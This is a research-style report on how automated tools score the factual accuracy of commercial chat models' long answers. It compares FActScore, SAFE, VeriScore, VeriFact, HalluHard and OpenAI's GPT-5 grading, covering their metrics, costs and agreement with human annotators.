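# How accurate are the long answers of commercial chat models, and do the models know when they are wrong? Evidence from automated evaluation

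## What does it mean for a long answer to be factually accurate?

Commercial chat models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini often answer questions in several paragraphs of prose. Each is built on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that this training favours plausible text but does not directly favour accurate text. The answers are therefore fluent and mostly right, but their errors read just like the rest. Such errors are commonly called *hallucinations*, though researchers define the term in several incompatible ways.

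Accuracy is easy to define for a short question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* sorts replies to questions with a single right answer into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, where the model gives no answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the 2025 model gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time, wrong 26% and abstained on 52%. Its predecessor o4-mini was right 24% of the time, wrong 75% and abstained on 1%. The two models gave nearly the same share of right answers, but o4-mini made almost three times as many errors. One mark per question is enough to show this difference, but it is not enough to describe the accuracy of a long answer.

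### One invented biography

Suppose someone asks for a short biography of Marta Ellingsen, a botanist who never existed, and a chat model replies:

> Marta Ellingsen (1871–1944) was a Norwegian botanist from Bergen. She studied at the University of Copenhagen and spent eleven summers collecting mosses on Svalbard. She kept bees, and her lectures inspired everyone who heard them.

Suppose also that the only evidence to hand is an encyclopedia article about her, equally invented. The reply comes apart into about eight pieces.

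| Claim | Encyclopedia article | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Her birth year was 1871 | Same | Supported |
| She died in 1944 | Same | Supported |
| She was a Norwegian botanist | Same | Supported |
| She came from Bergen | Same | Supported |
| She studied at the University of Copenhagen | University in Kristiania (now Oslo) | Unsupported |
| She spent eleven summers collecting mosses on Svalbard | Same | Supported |
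| She kept bees | No mention | Unsupported |
| Her lectures inspired everyone who heard them | No evidence could settle it | Uncheckable |

Each row is a *claim*, a short statement carrying one piece of information. Someone stricter would split "Norwegian botanist" into two claims. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) based their widely used measure on such claims, which they call atomic facts even when they are false. They check whether a particular source that readers would trust supports each claim, not whether the claim is true in some absolute sense.

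Because of that choice, a claim can be marked unsupported and still be true. Of the two unsupported claims in the table, the article contradicts the one about Copenhagen but doesn't mention bees, so Ellingsen may well have kept them. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example, in which a generated biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly named the director of the film *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's Wikipedia page supports this claim but Flaherty's does not, so a checker that uses only Flaherty's page marks it as unsupported. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) labels contradicted claims separately. For all six models tested, claims without support in the retrieved evidence far outnumbered claims that the evidence contradicted.

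*Factual precision* is the share of an answer's claims that are supported. For the Ellingsen reply, it is 5 out of 7 (71%) if the uncheckable claim is excluded and 5 out of 8 (63%) if it is included. Studies differ in which claims they count. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) counts only verifiable claims. Min and colleagues include in the denominator claims that their annotators judged irrelevant, which lowers the score.

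The amount of evidence available for checking can matter far more than that. On biographies of the same 183 people, Jafari and colleagues measured a precision of 13% for GPT-4o-mini, while Zhao and colleagues measured between 90% and 95% for the larger GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, and GPT-4o is better, but hardly by that much. Jafari and colleagues checked the biographies against a small set of retrieved documents, while Zhao and colleagues used Wikipedia and then Google, and this difference probably explains most of the gap.

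Precision has an obvious loophole. "Ellingsen was a botanist" scores 100%. *Factual recall* closes it by asking how much of what a good answer should contain is present and supported. If a good short biography of Ellingsen would include ten particular facts, and the reply covers five of them, its recall is 50%. Someone has to draw up the list, of course. Jafari and colleagues extract it from retrieved documents, and have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and again for its importance to the topic. A cheaper method skips the list and sets a target number of supported claims, K. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, state it compactly. With S supported claims among N in total:

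- precision P = S / N
- recall R = S / K, capped at 1
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if nothing is supported

With K set to 10 and the uncheckable claim left out, the Ellingsen reply has P = 0.71, R = 0.50 and an F1@10 of 0.59. The formula counts all supported claims equally, so a verified claim about bees would raise recall as much as one about her main discovery.

*Abstention* in a long answer can be total ("I have no reliable information about her") or partial, as when the model omits where she studied or says it is unsure. Total abstention can raise a score. In 2023 ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies that Min and colleagues requested. Their measure excludes those refusals and gives ChatGPT 58%; counting each refusal as zero would have given it 50%. A vague reply can also raise a score, because it makes few claims that could be wrong, and Jacovi and colleagues disqualify replies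 that evade the request.

*Self-knowledge* is a model's ability to tell which of its own claims are right and which are wrong. To test it, someone could give the eight claims back to the model one at a time and ask whether each is correct. A model with good self-knowledge would answer yes for the five supported claims and no for the one about Copenhagen. The Self-Known score measures how well a model recognizes its right claims, and the Self-Unknown score measures how well it recognizes its wrong ones.

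### Rates per claim and rates per answer

A strict marker would call the Ellingsen reply wrong because it contains an error, but would say the same of a reply in which every claim was false. Min and colleagues give the example of two answers, one with 67% of its claims supported and the other with 10%, which older all-or-nothing methods both scored at zero. Marking each sentence as right or wrong does not solve this, because ChatGPT's sentences in 2023 contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones.

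Still, readers do want to know whether an answer contains any errors at all. Someone about to forward an answer to a colleague, for example, can't learn this from a per-claim accuracy rate.

Take an error rate of 1%, so that one claim in a hundred is wrong, and an answer of 60 claims. Sixty is realistic: GPT-4o's biographies in one experiment by Zhao and colleagues averaged about 60 claims after the opening sentence. If each claim has the same 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all 60 are right is 0.99^60, or 55%. The share of answers with at least one error is then

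1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 0.45

or about 45%. For answers of ten claims it would be 10%, and for answers of 120 claims, 70%. "Only 1% of claims are wrong" and "nearly half of all answers contain an error" can both be true of the same model.

Real errors, however, cluster rather than occur independently, which lowers the share of flawed answers because the same number of errors falls into fewer answers. Suppose that nine questions in ten concern well-documented subjects, where 0.2% of claims are wrong, and the tenth concerns an obscure one, where 8.2% are wrong. The overall error rate is still 1%, but now only about 20% of the 60-claim answers contain an error.

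There is good evidence that errors cluster by subject. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision in 2023 was 80% for the most widely documented people and 16% for the rarest. Clustering within an answer looks much weaker. Zhao and colleagues took the claims of each biography in order and measured the correlation between errors. It was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. Their statistic compares each claim with the average of its own answer, so it can detect runs of errors within an answer but not differences in accuracy between answers. Most of the clustering is therefore likely to be between subjects.

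When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published error rates for both individual claims and whole answers. The prompts were representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and web browsing was on. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines the claim rate as the percentage of claims with a minor or major error, and the answer rate as the percentage of answers with at least one major error. The values come from the accompanying chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

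| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The error rate of gpt-5-thinking is 65% lower than o3's when measured by claims and 78% lower when measured by answers. One rate also cannot be calculated from the other. If every gpt-5-thinking answer had the average seven or eight claims and errors were independent, about 29% of answers would contain at least one error, major or minor, but the published rate is 4.8%. Part of that gap must arise because the published rate leaves out minor errors, and part may arise because errors cluster in the same answers. The published figures do not show how much each contributes.

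Sometimes the share of answers containing an error falls less than the share of claims that are false. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, that model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, but its full answers were only 18% less likely to contain any error. OpenAI ran this test on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. Such a gap is unsurprising when most answers already contain a mistake. For example, if each answer makes 60 independent claims, reducing the share of false claims from 3% to 2% reduces the share of answers with an error only from 84% to 70%.

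The definition of a "hallucination rate" also changes between releases, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for GPT-5.2, kept the two rates used for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead reports the percentage of answers that contain any error, measured on conversations that users had flagged, and cautions that the absolute rates should be much higher there than in ordinary use.

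### The world and the document

The discussion so far concerns accuracy about the world. But a user who pastes in a report and asks for a summary wants the summary to stick to the report. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of accuracy, and their benchmark tests only whether answers stick to the prompt, using 1,719 prompts that each include a document. An answer counts as accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support.

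The two standards can conflict. If a user supplies an article that wrongly places Ellingsen at Copenhagen, a faithful summary repeats the mistake, and a summary that corrects it to Kristiania is true but unfaithful. The rest of this report is about accuracy about the world.

A third standard is whether an answer is consistent with the model's training data and the user's input. It accounts for much of the confusion over the word "hallucination". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for output that fails this standard, so a model that faithfully repeats a falsehood from its training data is factually wrong but has not hallucinated. Fan and colleagues similarly define hallucination as a lack of grounding, either in a supplied document or in what the model learned during training. OpenAI's rates, by contrast, count factual errors. Distinguishing hallucination from factual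 error is useful to model builders because the remedies differ. Refusing when unsure, for example, reduces hallucination in the *HalluLens* sense without adding any knowledge. The standard is hard to apply to commercial products because outsiders cannot inspect the training data. *HalluLens* therefore assumes that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia. Fan and colleagues instead make the models cite their sources, then check whether the sources exist and contain what the models attribute to them.

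### Judging a commercial product from outside

Commercial models are hard to study partly because their training data is hidden, and also because their makers usually let outsiders do little more than send questions and read the replies. By contrast, anyone can download the internal numbers of an open-weight model, so a researcher can study what happens inside it as it writes a false claim, and can rerun the same model years later.

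It can even be unclear which model gave an answer. At launch, GPT-5 was a system of several models, with a router that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI kept training the router on users' behaviour, and switched users who had reached their usage limit to smaller versions. Two people could therefore ask "GPT-5" the same question in the same week and get answers from different models. OpenAI also updates its models after release. It takes comparison figures for older models from their latest versions, and notes that these may differ from the figures it published at launch. Older models are eventually withdrawn. When GPT-5.4 arrived, OpenAI kept GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT for three more months, until June 5, 2026, after which nobody could repeat a test of it there.

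Web search also affects factuality scores. ChatGPT browses by default, but many requests through the API, which software developers and most researchers use, involve no browsing. A study run through the API may therefore describe a less accurate product than the one the public uses. When a model does search, its score depends partly on what it finds on the web. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 on a test of web research, it acknowledged that the scores also reflected changes to its search system and to the internet between the two test dates, and that search in ChatGPT can differ slightly from search in the API. A factuality score therefore applies to a specific model version, tested on a specific date with a specific search setting.

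People cannot recheck long answers in useful numbers every time something changes, because the work is slow and expensive. Min and colleagues hired freelancers at $15 to $25 an hour and spent about $4 on each short biography, so checking the 6,500 answers in their larger comparison would have cost about $26,000. Those answers, from 2023, contained 26 to 41 claims each and were checked only against Wikipedia. Harder material takes longer. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates label some 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took around ten hours because the annotators had to understand the academic papers before they could judge the claims about them. At that pace, checking just the first reply to each of the benchmark's 750 questions on law, medicine and research would take about 750 hours for a single model, and its maker might well have replaced it by then. Evaluators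 therefore use other language models to split the answers into claims and check each one.

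## How do automated tools turn an answer into a score?

Most automated tools released since 2023 score an answer in three steps. A claim extractor splits the answer into claims, a verifier compares each claim with evidence, and a formula turns the verdicts into a number. Seemingly minor differences between the tools, such as how they treat a claim that the evidence doesn't mention, can change a score substantially.

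### The common procedure

A typical tool would process the invented biography of Marta Ellingsen in seven steps.

1. Collect answers. The evaluator sends the model a fixed list of prompts, such as "Tell me a bio of Marta Ellingsen", and saves the replies. If the model declines, the evaluator has to decide whether that reply counts.
2. Extract claims. A language model turns "She studied at the University of Copenhagen and spent eleven summers collecting mosses on Svalbard" into two claims.
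3. Make each claim understandable on its own. Nobody can look up "She kept bees", so the tool rewrites it as "Marta Ellingsen kept bees". Researchers call this *decontextualization*.
4. Drop uncheckable claims, here the one about her inspiring lectures.
5. Fetch evidence, either passages from a stored copy of Wikipedia or results from a search engine.
6. Judge each claim. A language model receives the claim together with the evidence and outputs a verdict, usually "supported" or "unsupported".
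7. Aggregate the verdicts into a score for the answer, and the scores of many answers into a score for the model.

Some tools skip steps, and tools also differ in how they calculate the final score. Suppose a model writes one answer with 10 claims, 5 of them supported, and another with 40 claims, 36 of them supported. Averaging the two answers' precision, 50% and 90%, gives 70%. Pooling all 50 claims gives 82%, because the longer, better answer carries more weight. FActScore averages over answers, while the formula for HalluHard pools the claims.

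### Biographies checked against Wikipedia

Min and colleagues chose biographies for FActScore because biographies contain specific statements that are rarely matters of opinion, and because Wikipedia covers people well and seldom contradicts itself. They drew 183 people from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, sampling evenly across five levels of prominence and four regions of the world. The sample therefore probably has a much larger share of obscure people than ordinary users' questions do, which lowers the scores. The larger automated comparison used 500 other people.

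FActScore extracts claims by splitting a biography into sentences and passing each one to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, with instructions to break it down further. Human annotators who revised these lists split claims in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, but Min and colleagues judged the unedited lists close enough to the human ones to use in the automated version. FActScore doesn't rewrite claims to replace pronouns. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of "His notable film credits include The Game", which FActScore extracted from a biography of Lanny Flaherty. The pronoun does little harm in FActScore, because the tool looks for evidence only on the Wikipedia page of the biography's subject. It retrieves the five passages from that page that best match the claim, each at most 256 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one).

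Min and colleagues tried four kinds of verifier:

- The simplest gives a language model the claim followed by "True or False?" and no evidence, so the model has to rely on what it remembers.
- Another puts the five retrieved passages in front of the same question.
- A third, called nonparametric probability, asks no question at all. It hides each token of the claim in turn, has a separate model estimate from the reference text how likely the hidden token is, and accepts the claim if the average likelihood passes a threshold.
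- The last combines retrieval with nonparametric probability and accepts a claim only if both methods do.

The case of the architect Samuel Oboh shows why combining methods can help. An answer stated that he was Nigerian. The verifier without evidence and the one with retrieved passages both accepted this, apparently because his name seems Nigerian. The likelihood method rejected the claim because of a passage that calls him a Canadian architect.

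With C as the evidence source, the score is:

- for one answer, f = (claims that C supports) / (all claims in the answer)
- for a model, FActScore = the average of f over the prompts that the model did not refuse

This formula assumes that whether C supports a claim is not open to debate, that all claims matter equally, and that C does not contradict itself. The second assumption is false for most writing, but it saves the evaluator from deciding how much each claim matters. Min and colleagues accept that the measure doesn't suit debatable subjects or sources that often conflict.

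Leaving out refusals can make a cautious model look better, so Min and colleagues recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of claims next to the score. Their formula leaves out refusals, but the software they released doesn't detect them by default and sends them to the claim extractor like any other reply. The software also lowers the score of any answer with fewer than ten claims, which is about two sentences' worth. Its default evidence is a copy of Wikipedia from April 1, 2023, so a model loses points for correctly mentioning later events unless the evaluator loads a newer copy.

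The FActScore software offers two recommended verifiers, one built on ChatGPT with retrieval and the other on an open-weight model with retrieval and nonparametric probability. Their scores for a dozen models from 2023 correlate almost perfectly (0.99), but the levels differ. GPT-4 scored 73% with the first and 60% with the second. Later researchers have also replaced other parts. *FactAlign* (2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo where the original used InstructGPT, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of the whole tool. "FActScore" now refers to several related measurements, so a percentage is hard to interpret without the verifier and the date of the evidence.

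### A web search for every claim

Wei and colleagues, in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), extended the approach beyond biographies. Their prompt set, LongFact, contains 2,280 prompts written by GPT-4, 60 on each of 38 topics. Some ask about particular objects, such as people or places, and others about broad concepts. They also added a request to give as many details and examples as possible, a practice that *FactAlign* copied. The answers are therefore probably longer than those an ordinary user receives.

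The accompanying tool is SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. Song and colleagues report that it extracts claims with a nearly unchanged version of FActScore's prompt and then adds two steps. A language model rewrites each claim to replace vague references, then judges whether the claim is relevant enough to check. According to Fan and colleagues, a model next writes a search query for each claim, sends it to Serper, a service that returns Google results, and uses those results to write another query. After five rounds, the model assesses whether the combined results support the claim. An answer with 40 claims needs about 200 searches.

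A web search can find evidence that the subject's own Wikipedia page lacks, such as who directed a film the actor appeared in. It also makes the score depend on what Google returns that day. *FactAlign* replaced Google with Wikipedia to save money. Its counts still correlated with SAFE's across answers, at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims.

### What F1@K rewards

Wei and colleagues also introduced F1@K, the score that combines precision with a target number of supported claims. Take an answer with 40 claims, 36 of them supported, and set K to 64:

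- precision P = 36 / 40 = 0.90
- recall R = 36 / 64 = 0.56
- F1@64 = 2 × 0.90 × 0.56 / (0.90 + 0.56) ≈ 0.69

Nine claims in ten hold up, yet the score is 0.69, because the answer is 28 supported claims short of the target.

Some algebra shows what the measure encourages. With S supported claims among N, and S no greater than K, the formula reduces to

F1@K = 2S / (N + K)

or 72 / 104 in the example. Now suppose the model adds one more claim. On average the score rises whenever the new claim's chance of being supported is greater than S / (N + K), which is half the current score. Here that is about 35%. A model could therefore raise its score by adding guesses that are more likely wrong than right. An answer with 70 claims, 56 of them supported, scores 0.84 at the same K, well ahead of the 40-claim answer, although it contains 14 unsupported claims instead of 4. Once an answer has K supported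 claims the incentive disappears, because recall can't rise any further and a weak guess only lowers precision.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the reader. Someone compiling notes may prefer 56 good claims with 14 bad ones, but someone asking about a drug dose probably won't. Song and colleagues note that F1@K favours longer answers, and say it is debatable whether longer answers are always better.

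### Claims that nobody could check

The early tools extract claims from every statement, which works tolerably for biographies and badly for most other prose. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's method produced claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". It also split one sentence about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena, into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Trivial claims raise measured precision, opinions lower it, and overlapping claims cause the same fact to be counted several times.

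VeriScore extracts only *verifiable* claims. Each must describe a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The extractor skips advice, opinions, fiction and personal experience. It processes the answer one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before and one after as context, so it can replace pronouns without a separate rewriting step. It found 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's replies to requests for fiction, compared with 2.31 in continuations of non-fiction books. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments.

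VeriScore uses the claim itself as the search query and takes up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a snippet of text. A claim passes only if every part of it is supported. Song and colleagues began with three verdicts (supported, contradicted and inconclusive), then merged the last two because contradictions were so rare. When people labelled 320 claims from the search results, they marked 176 as supported, 135 as inconclusive and only 9 as contradicted. An "unsupported" verdict from VeriScore therefore nearly always means that the snippets were inconclusive.

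One such claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned the era and stuffed tigers together, and Song and colleagues could neither confirm nor refute the claim after a long search of their own. This happens more often with claims that connect several facts or make a general point about history. Such claims are common in explanations but rare in biographies.

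VeriScore's final score is F1@K, with K set for each type of prompt to the median number of claims that the tested models produced. K was 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies and 11 for everyday ChatGPT prompts. K therefore depends on which models are compared, and adding a few that produce more claims would raise K for every model.

### Lost conditions and missing facts

Splitting a text can also change its meaning. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discusses an answer about what would happen to the price of gold if people stopped wanting gold jewelry. SAFE extracted the claim that the price could drop by 20–50% or more but left out the condition, so the verifier checked a forecast that the answer never made. SAFE also missed the causal link that was the point of the passage.

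Four annotators reviewed 451 claims that SAFE extracted and found about 13% incomplete. Of the incomplete claims, half had lost a condition, 38% contained an ambiguous reference and 6% lacked one side of a comparison. Each answer also contained, on average, 1.2 relations of time, cause or condition that no claim captured.

VeriFact adds a repair stage to SAFE's extraction. Three language models check for incomplete claims, and a claim that any one of them flags is rewritten with its missing context. To find relations that the extraction skipped, a program marks the parts of the original answer that no claim covers. The models then write a new claim for each part they judge to state an important relation. Together, the three models flagged 89% of the incomplete claims that humans had found, but they also flagged many complete ones. This does little damage, since a complete claim should remain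 correct after an unnecessary rewrite.

On a set of answers chosen because they caused many such problems, the repair stage reduced the share of incomplete claims from 57% with SAFE to 23%, and the number of missing relations per answer from 1.22 to 0.76. More importantly, when annotators completed the defective claims by hand, a quarter of the repaired claims received a different verdict. Fewer were supported and more were contradicted. Careless extraction seems to inflate models' scores, presumably because a claim without its conditions is vaguer and so easier to match with something on the web.

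Liu and colleagues also object to F1@K because it sets the same K for every prompt, although a question about a capital city needs fewer facts than one about the causes of a war. Their benchmark, FactRBench, replaces K with a list of reference facts for each of its 1,096 prompts, and recall is the share of those facts that an answer covers. In one case, a model correctly replied that English was not the official language of the United States at the federal level, but the user had asked why. The answer's precision was 100% and its recall was 34%.

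For 649 prompts that people had sent to chat models, the lists contain claims from four language models' answers that passed VeriFact's check. For the other 447 prompts, which come from Reddit forums on science, history, economics and engineering, the lists contain facts from popular human answers. Scores depend heavily on the source of the list. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, covered 77% of the facts on the model-written lists and 17% of those on the Reddit lists. The first figure is inflated because GPT-4o's own answers supplied part of the model-written lists. But models that supplied no answers show a similar gap, probably mainly because people on Reddit mention different things from language models. Recall against a list is more meaningful than recall against a number, but it still measures how closely an answer resembles those of whoever wrote the list.

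FactRBench includes the full text of the web pages used as evidence, so later evaluators can check new models against the same material. Few other tools include this text, and without it, scores computed at different times may be based on different evidence.

### Opening the cited source

SAFE reads Google snippets, which are only a line or two long, so it is likely to miss evidence in a table on page 14 of a PDF and mark a true claim as unsupported. It can also accept a false claim because an ambiguous snippet seems to support it. The judge for HalluHard, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations by Fan and colleagues, is designed to avoid both errors by retrieving the documents themselves.

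HalluHard makes models cite their sources, so for answers on law, medicine and research, an extractor can pull out claims that each pair a reference with the content attributed to it. For each claim, a planning model writes a search query, receives five candidate sources and decides whether it has enough evidence. If not, it refines the query and tries again, up to five times. In each round the judge typically downloads up to two web pages and one PDF, cuts the text into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, roughly 1,500 words in all. GPT-5-mini then checks whether the cited source exists as described and whether it contains the content attributed to it. If the judge can't decide, the claim goes to a model that can browse the web freely.

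A failure on either question makes the claim a hallucination:

H = hallucinated claims / extracted and verifiable claims

In one example, a model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA and wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The claim passes the reference check because the paper exists and is cited correctly, but it fails the content check because the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Checking only a snippet of the paper would probably have missed this error. A true statement also counts as a hallucination if its cited source doesn't contain it, so H is stricter than a rate of factual errors and the two can't be compared directly.

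To limit the expense, the judge checks only five randomly chosen claims from each answer. Fixing the number also stops long answers from dominating the total. It probably doesn't prevent models from improving their score by writing less, though Fan and colleagues argue that it does. A random sample has, on average, the same error rate as the whole answer, so a model that makes only a few safe claims would still do well.

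Programming questions need a different method because an answer may define its own functions, and a web search for one of their names would wrongly suggest that the model had hallucinated it. GPT-5-mini instead checks the whole answer using web search and marks it as hallucinated if it contains at least one invented package, import or function call. The benchmark's headline average therefore combines three hallucination rates measured per claim with one measured per answer.

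### How OpenAI graded GPT-5

For the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI used prompts from both LongFact and FActScore but replaced their grading tools with o3, a reasoning model it had released earlier that year. One call to o3 lists the factual claims in an answer that are relevant to the prompt. OpenAI instructed it to expect as many as 100 claims, write each as a self-contained sentence, list repeated claims once and ignore fiction. Further instances of o3 then check the claims in batches of ten. They can browse the web, running up to three searches per claim, and must mark each claim as true, false or unsure, with links and excerpts as evidence.

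Each batch comes with the original prompt and the full answer. OpenAI instructs the grader not to count an error if the extractor has garbled a claim and the evidence contradicts the claim but not the answer. VeriFact addresses the same problem by rewriting.

When OpenAI tested models without web access, it also had the grader ignore any statement that no reliable information about a person is available online, even if the statement was false. This exemption is fair to a model that can't look anything up, and it removes a penalty for declining to guess.

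OpenAI reported the resulting error rates per claim but did not report recall or F1@K. Its GPT-5 results on LongFact therefore don't penalize short answers, and they measure something different from SAFE scores on the same prompts. The error rates for real ChatGPT conversations came from another grader, also a language model with web access.

o3 was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers. Its web searches should limit any bias. Any leniency toward its own mistakes would have made o3 look more accurate and narrowed GPT-5's reported lead over it.

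The "unsure" option separates OpenAI's method from most academic tools, which count a claim as a failure if they find no evidence for it. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) uses an even more lenient checking prompt, which counts partly true, vague and unverifiable claims as true, so only clear falsehoods count as false. The methods would score the claim that Ellingsen kept bees, which the evidence doesn't address, as follows.

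| Method | Verdict on the bees | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore | Unsupported | Lowers precision |
| VeriFact | Undecided | Lowers precision |
| HalluHard judge | Depends on the source the model cited | Counts as a hallucination if that source doesn't mention bees |
| OpenAI's grader for GPT-5 | Unsure | Not marked false |
| *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* | True | Counts as correct |

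Far more claims lack evidence than are contradicted by it, so how a tool treats claims without evidence can be enough to make the error rate look high or low. It is also unclear from OpenAI's description whether "unsure" claims remain in the denominator, which would lower the error rate.

### What automated checking costs

Min and colleagues estimated that FActScore costs about $1 in fees per 100 sentences. At that rate, checking an eight-sentence ChatGPT biography would cost 8 cents, a fiftieth of the $4 they paid for a human check. Later tools cost more because they produce better claims and use broader evidence. In 2024, Song and colleagues found that SAFE's rewriting and relevance steps with GPT-4 took 35 minutes for 100 claims when run one after another, and that the fixed instructions alone cost about $1.70. VeriScore with commercial models cost $1,038 for 400 answers, or $2.60 each,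 which is not much less than a freelancer's check. Song and colleagues therefore trained open-weight models to do the same work, which removes the fees for commercial models but still involves waiting.

Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VeriFastScore* that scoring an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims requires 14 calls to the extractor, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verifier. These 60 calls take around 100 seconds. Their replacement searches once per sentence, puts all the snippets and the answer into a single prompt, and has one small model list and judge the claims in the same pass. They report a 39% saving on search fees, which corresponds to running 14 searches instead of 23.

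| Method | Published cost or time |
|---|---|
| Human check of a short biography (2023) | $4 |
| FActScore (2023) | $1 per 100 sentences |
| VeriScore with commercial models (2024) | $2.60 per answer |
| VeriScore with open-weight models | About 100 seconds per answer |
| VeriFastScore (2025) | About 23 seconds per answer |
| HalluHard judge (2026) | About 1 cent per answer in search fees, plus the use of GPT-5-mini |

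Rajendhran and colleagues report an overall speedup of 6.6 times, although the average times they list, 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for the single-pass model, imply a speedup of about 4.5. The single-pass model was trained on VeriScore's verdicts, so it reproduces VeriScore's mistakes. It also skips some claims. It calculates recall differently too, dividing the number of verifiable claims by K whether or not the evidence supports them. With this formula, the answer with 40 claims, 36 of them supported, would score 0.74 at K = 64 instead of 0.69.

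Fan and colleagues found that the HalluHard judge took about as long as an OpenAI model with web search given the same task, and cost roughly a third as much. VeriFact is expensive because several models review every claim before the first search, and Liu and colleagues concede that it may be impractical at scale.

Other recent designs try to avoid unnecessary searches. FaStFact, as *ElementCheck* (2026) summarizes it, extracts claims from larger chunks of text, checks how confident the model is about each one, and searches only for the doubtful ones, using longer passages from documents instead of snippets. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims, either judges each group immediately or searches first, depending on confidence, and stores the evidence for reuse. Ten claims about Ellingsen's years on Svalbard might then need one search instead of ten. But when the verifier is confident enough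 to skip the search, its verdict depends on a language model's memory, which may contain the same errors as the answer under test.

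## How far can the automated verdicts be trusted?

Researchers usually test an automated checker by having people label the same claims and counting how often its verdicts match theirs. They have done this for most of the tools, but the samples range from about a hundred claims to 16,000, and the labelers did not always have the same evidence as the tool.

### Agreement with human labels

Min and colleagues tested FActScore against their freelancers' labels for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, which combines a language model with a search engine, wrote the biographies in 2023. Pairs of freelancers independently labelled a tenth of the biographies and agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system. The table compares the human scores with those of the two recommended automated versions.

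| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Open-weight model with retrieval and nonparametric probability | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

Both automated versions rank the three systems correctly. The paper's reported error of less than 2 points holds only if the evaluator picks the best version for each system, which requires human labels. The open-weight version scored Perplexity AI 10 points too low, which shrank its lead over ChatGPT from 13 points to 3. Even random verdicts can produce a total close to the human score. Tossing a coin for each claim would have given every system about 50%, within 9 points of the human score for both InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

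SAFE's best-known result comes from the same biographies. Wei and colleagues compared its verdicts with the freelancers' labels on about 16,000 claims, and they matched on 72%. The researchers then checked a random sample of 100 mismatches themselves and judged SAFE correct in 76. If every shared verdict was right, SAFE was right on about 93% of all claims and the freelancers on at most 79%.

The sample contained only claims on which SAFE and the freelancers disagreed, so it excluded any errors they shared. Rechecking only disagreements can raise a tool's score but never lower it. The comparison was also uneven, because the freelancers had to go by Wikipedia while SAFE searched the whole web. A true claim that Wikipedia omits counts in SAFE's favor even though the freelancer followed the instructions correctly. With only 100 cases, SAFE's true success rate on such disagreements could easily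 be anywhere from 67% to 84%. The result does show that a disagreement with crowd workers is weak evidence that the tool made a mistake, but it doesn't show that SAFE judges evidence better than a person who has the same evidence.

Zhao and colleagues had three annotators label 786 biography claims using the whole web. SAFE matched the majority label on 84.5% of the claims, while FActScore, which relies on a single Wikipedia page, matched it on 70.0%. The researchers' own tool, which tries Wikipedia first and then runs one Google search, matched it on 89.3%.

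The HalluHard judge was tested on far fewer claims, the 120 or so from ten research answers that the two postgraduates had labelled. The postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the cited source contains what the answer attributes to it. The HalluHard judge matched their consensus on 87.9% of the claims, an OpenAI model with web search on 84.9% and SAFE on 81.8%. The HalluHard judge is plausibly better than SAFE here, since it opens the documents and SAFE doesn't, but the gap between them is only six or seven claims. The margin of error on each figure is about as large as that gap, and larger still if errors cluster within answers. All ten answers come from one of the benchmark's four subject areas, so Fan and colleagues' figures are weak evidence about verdicts in law or medicine.

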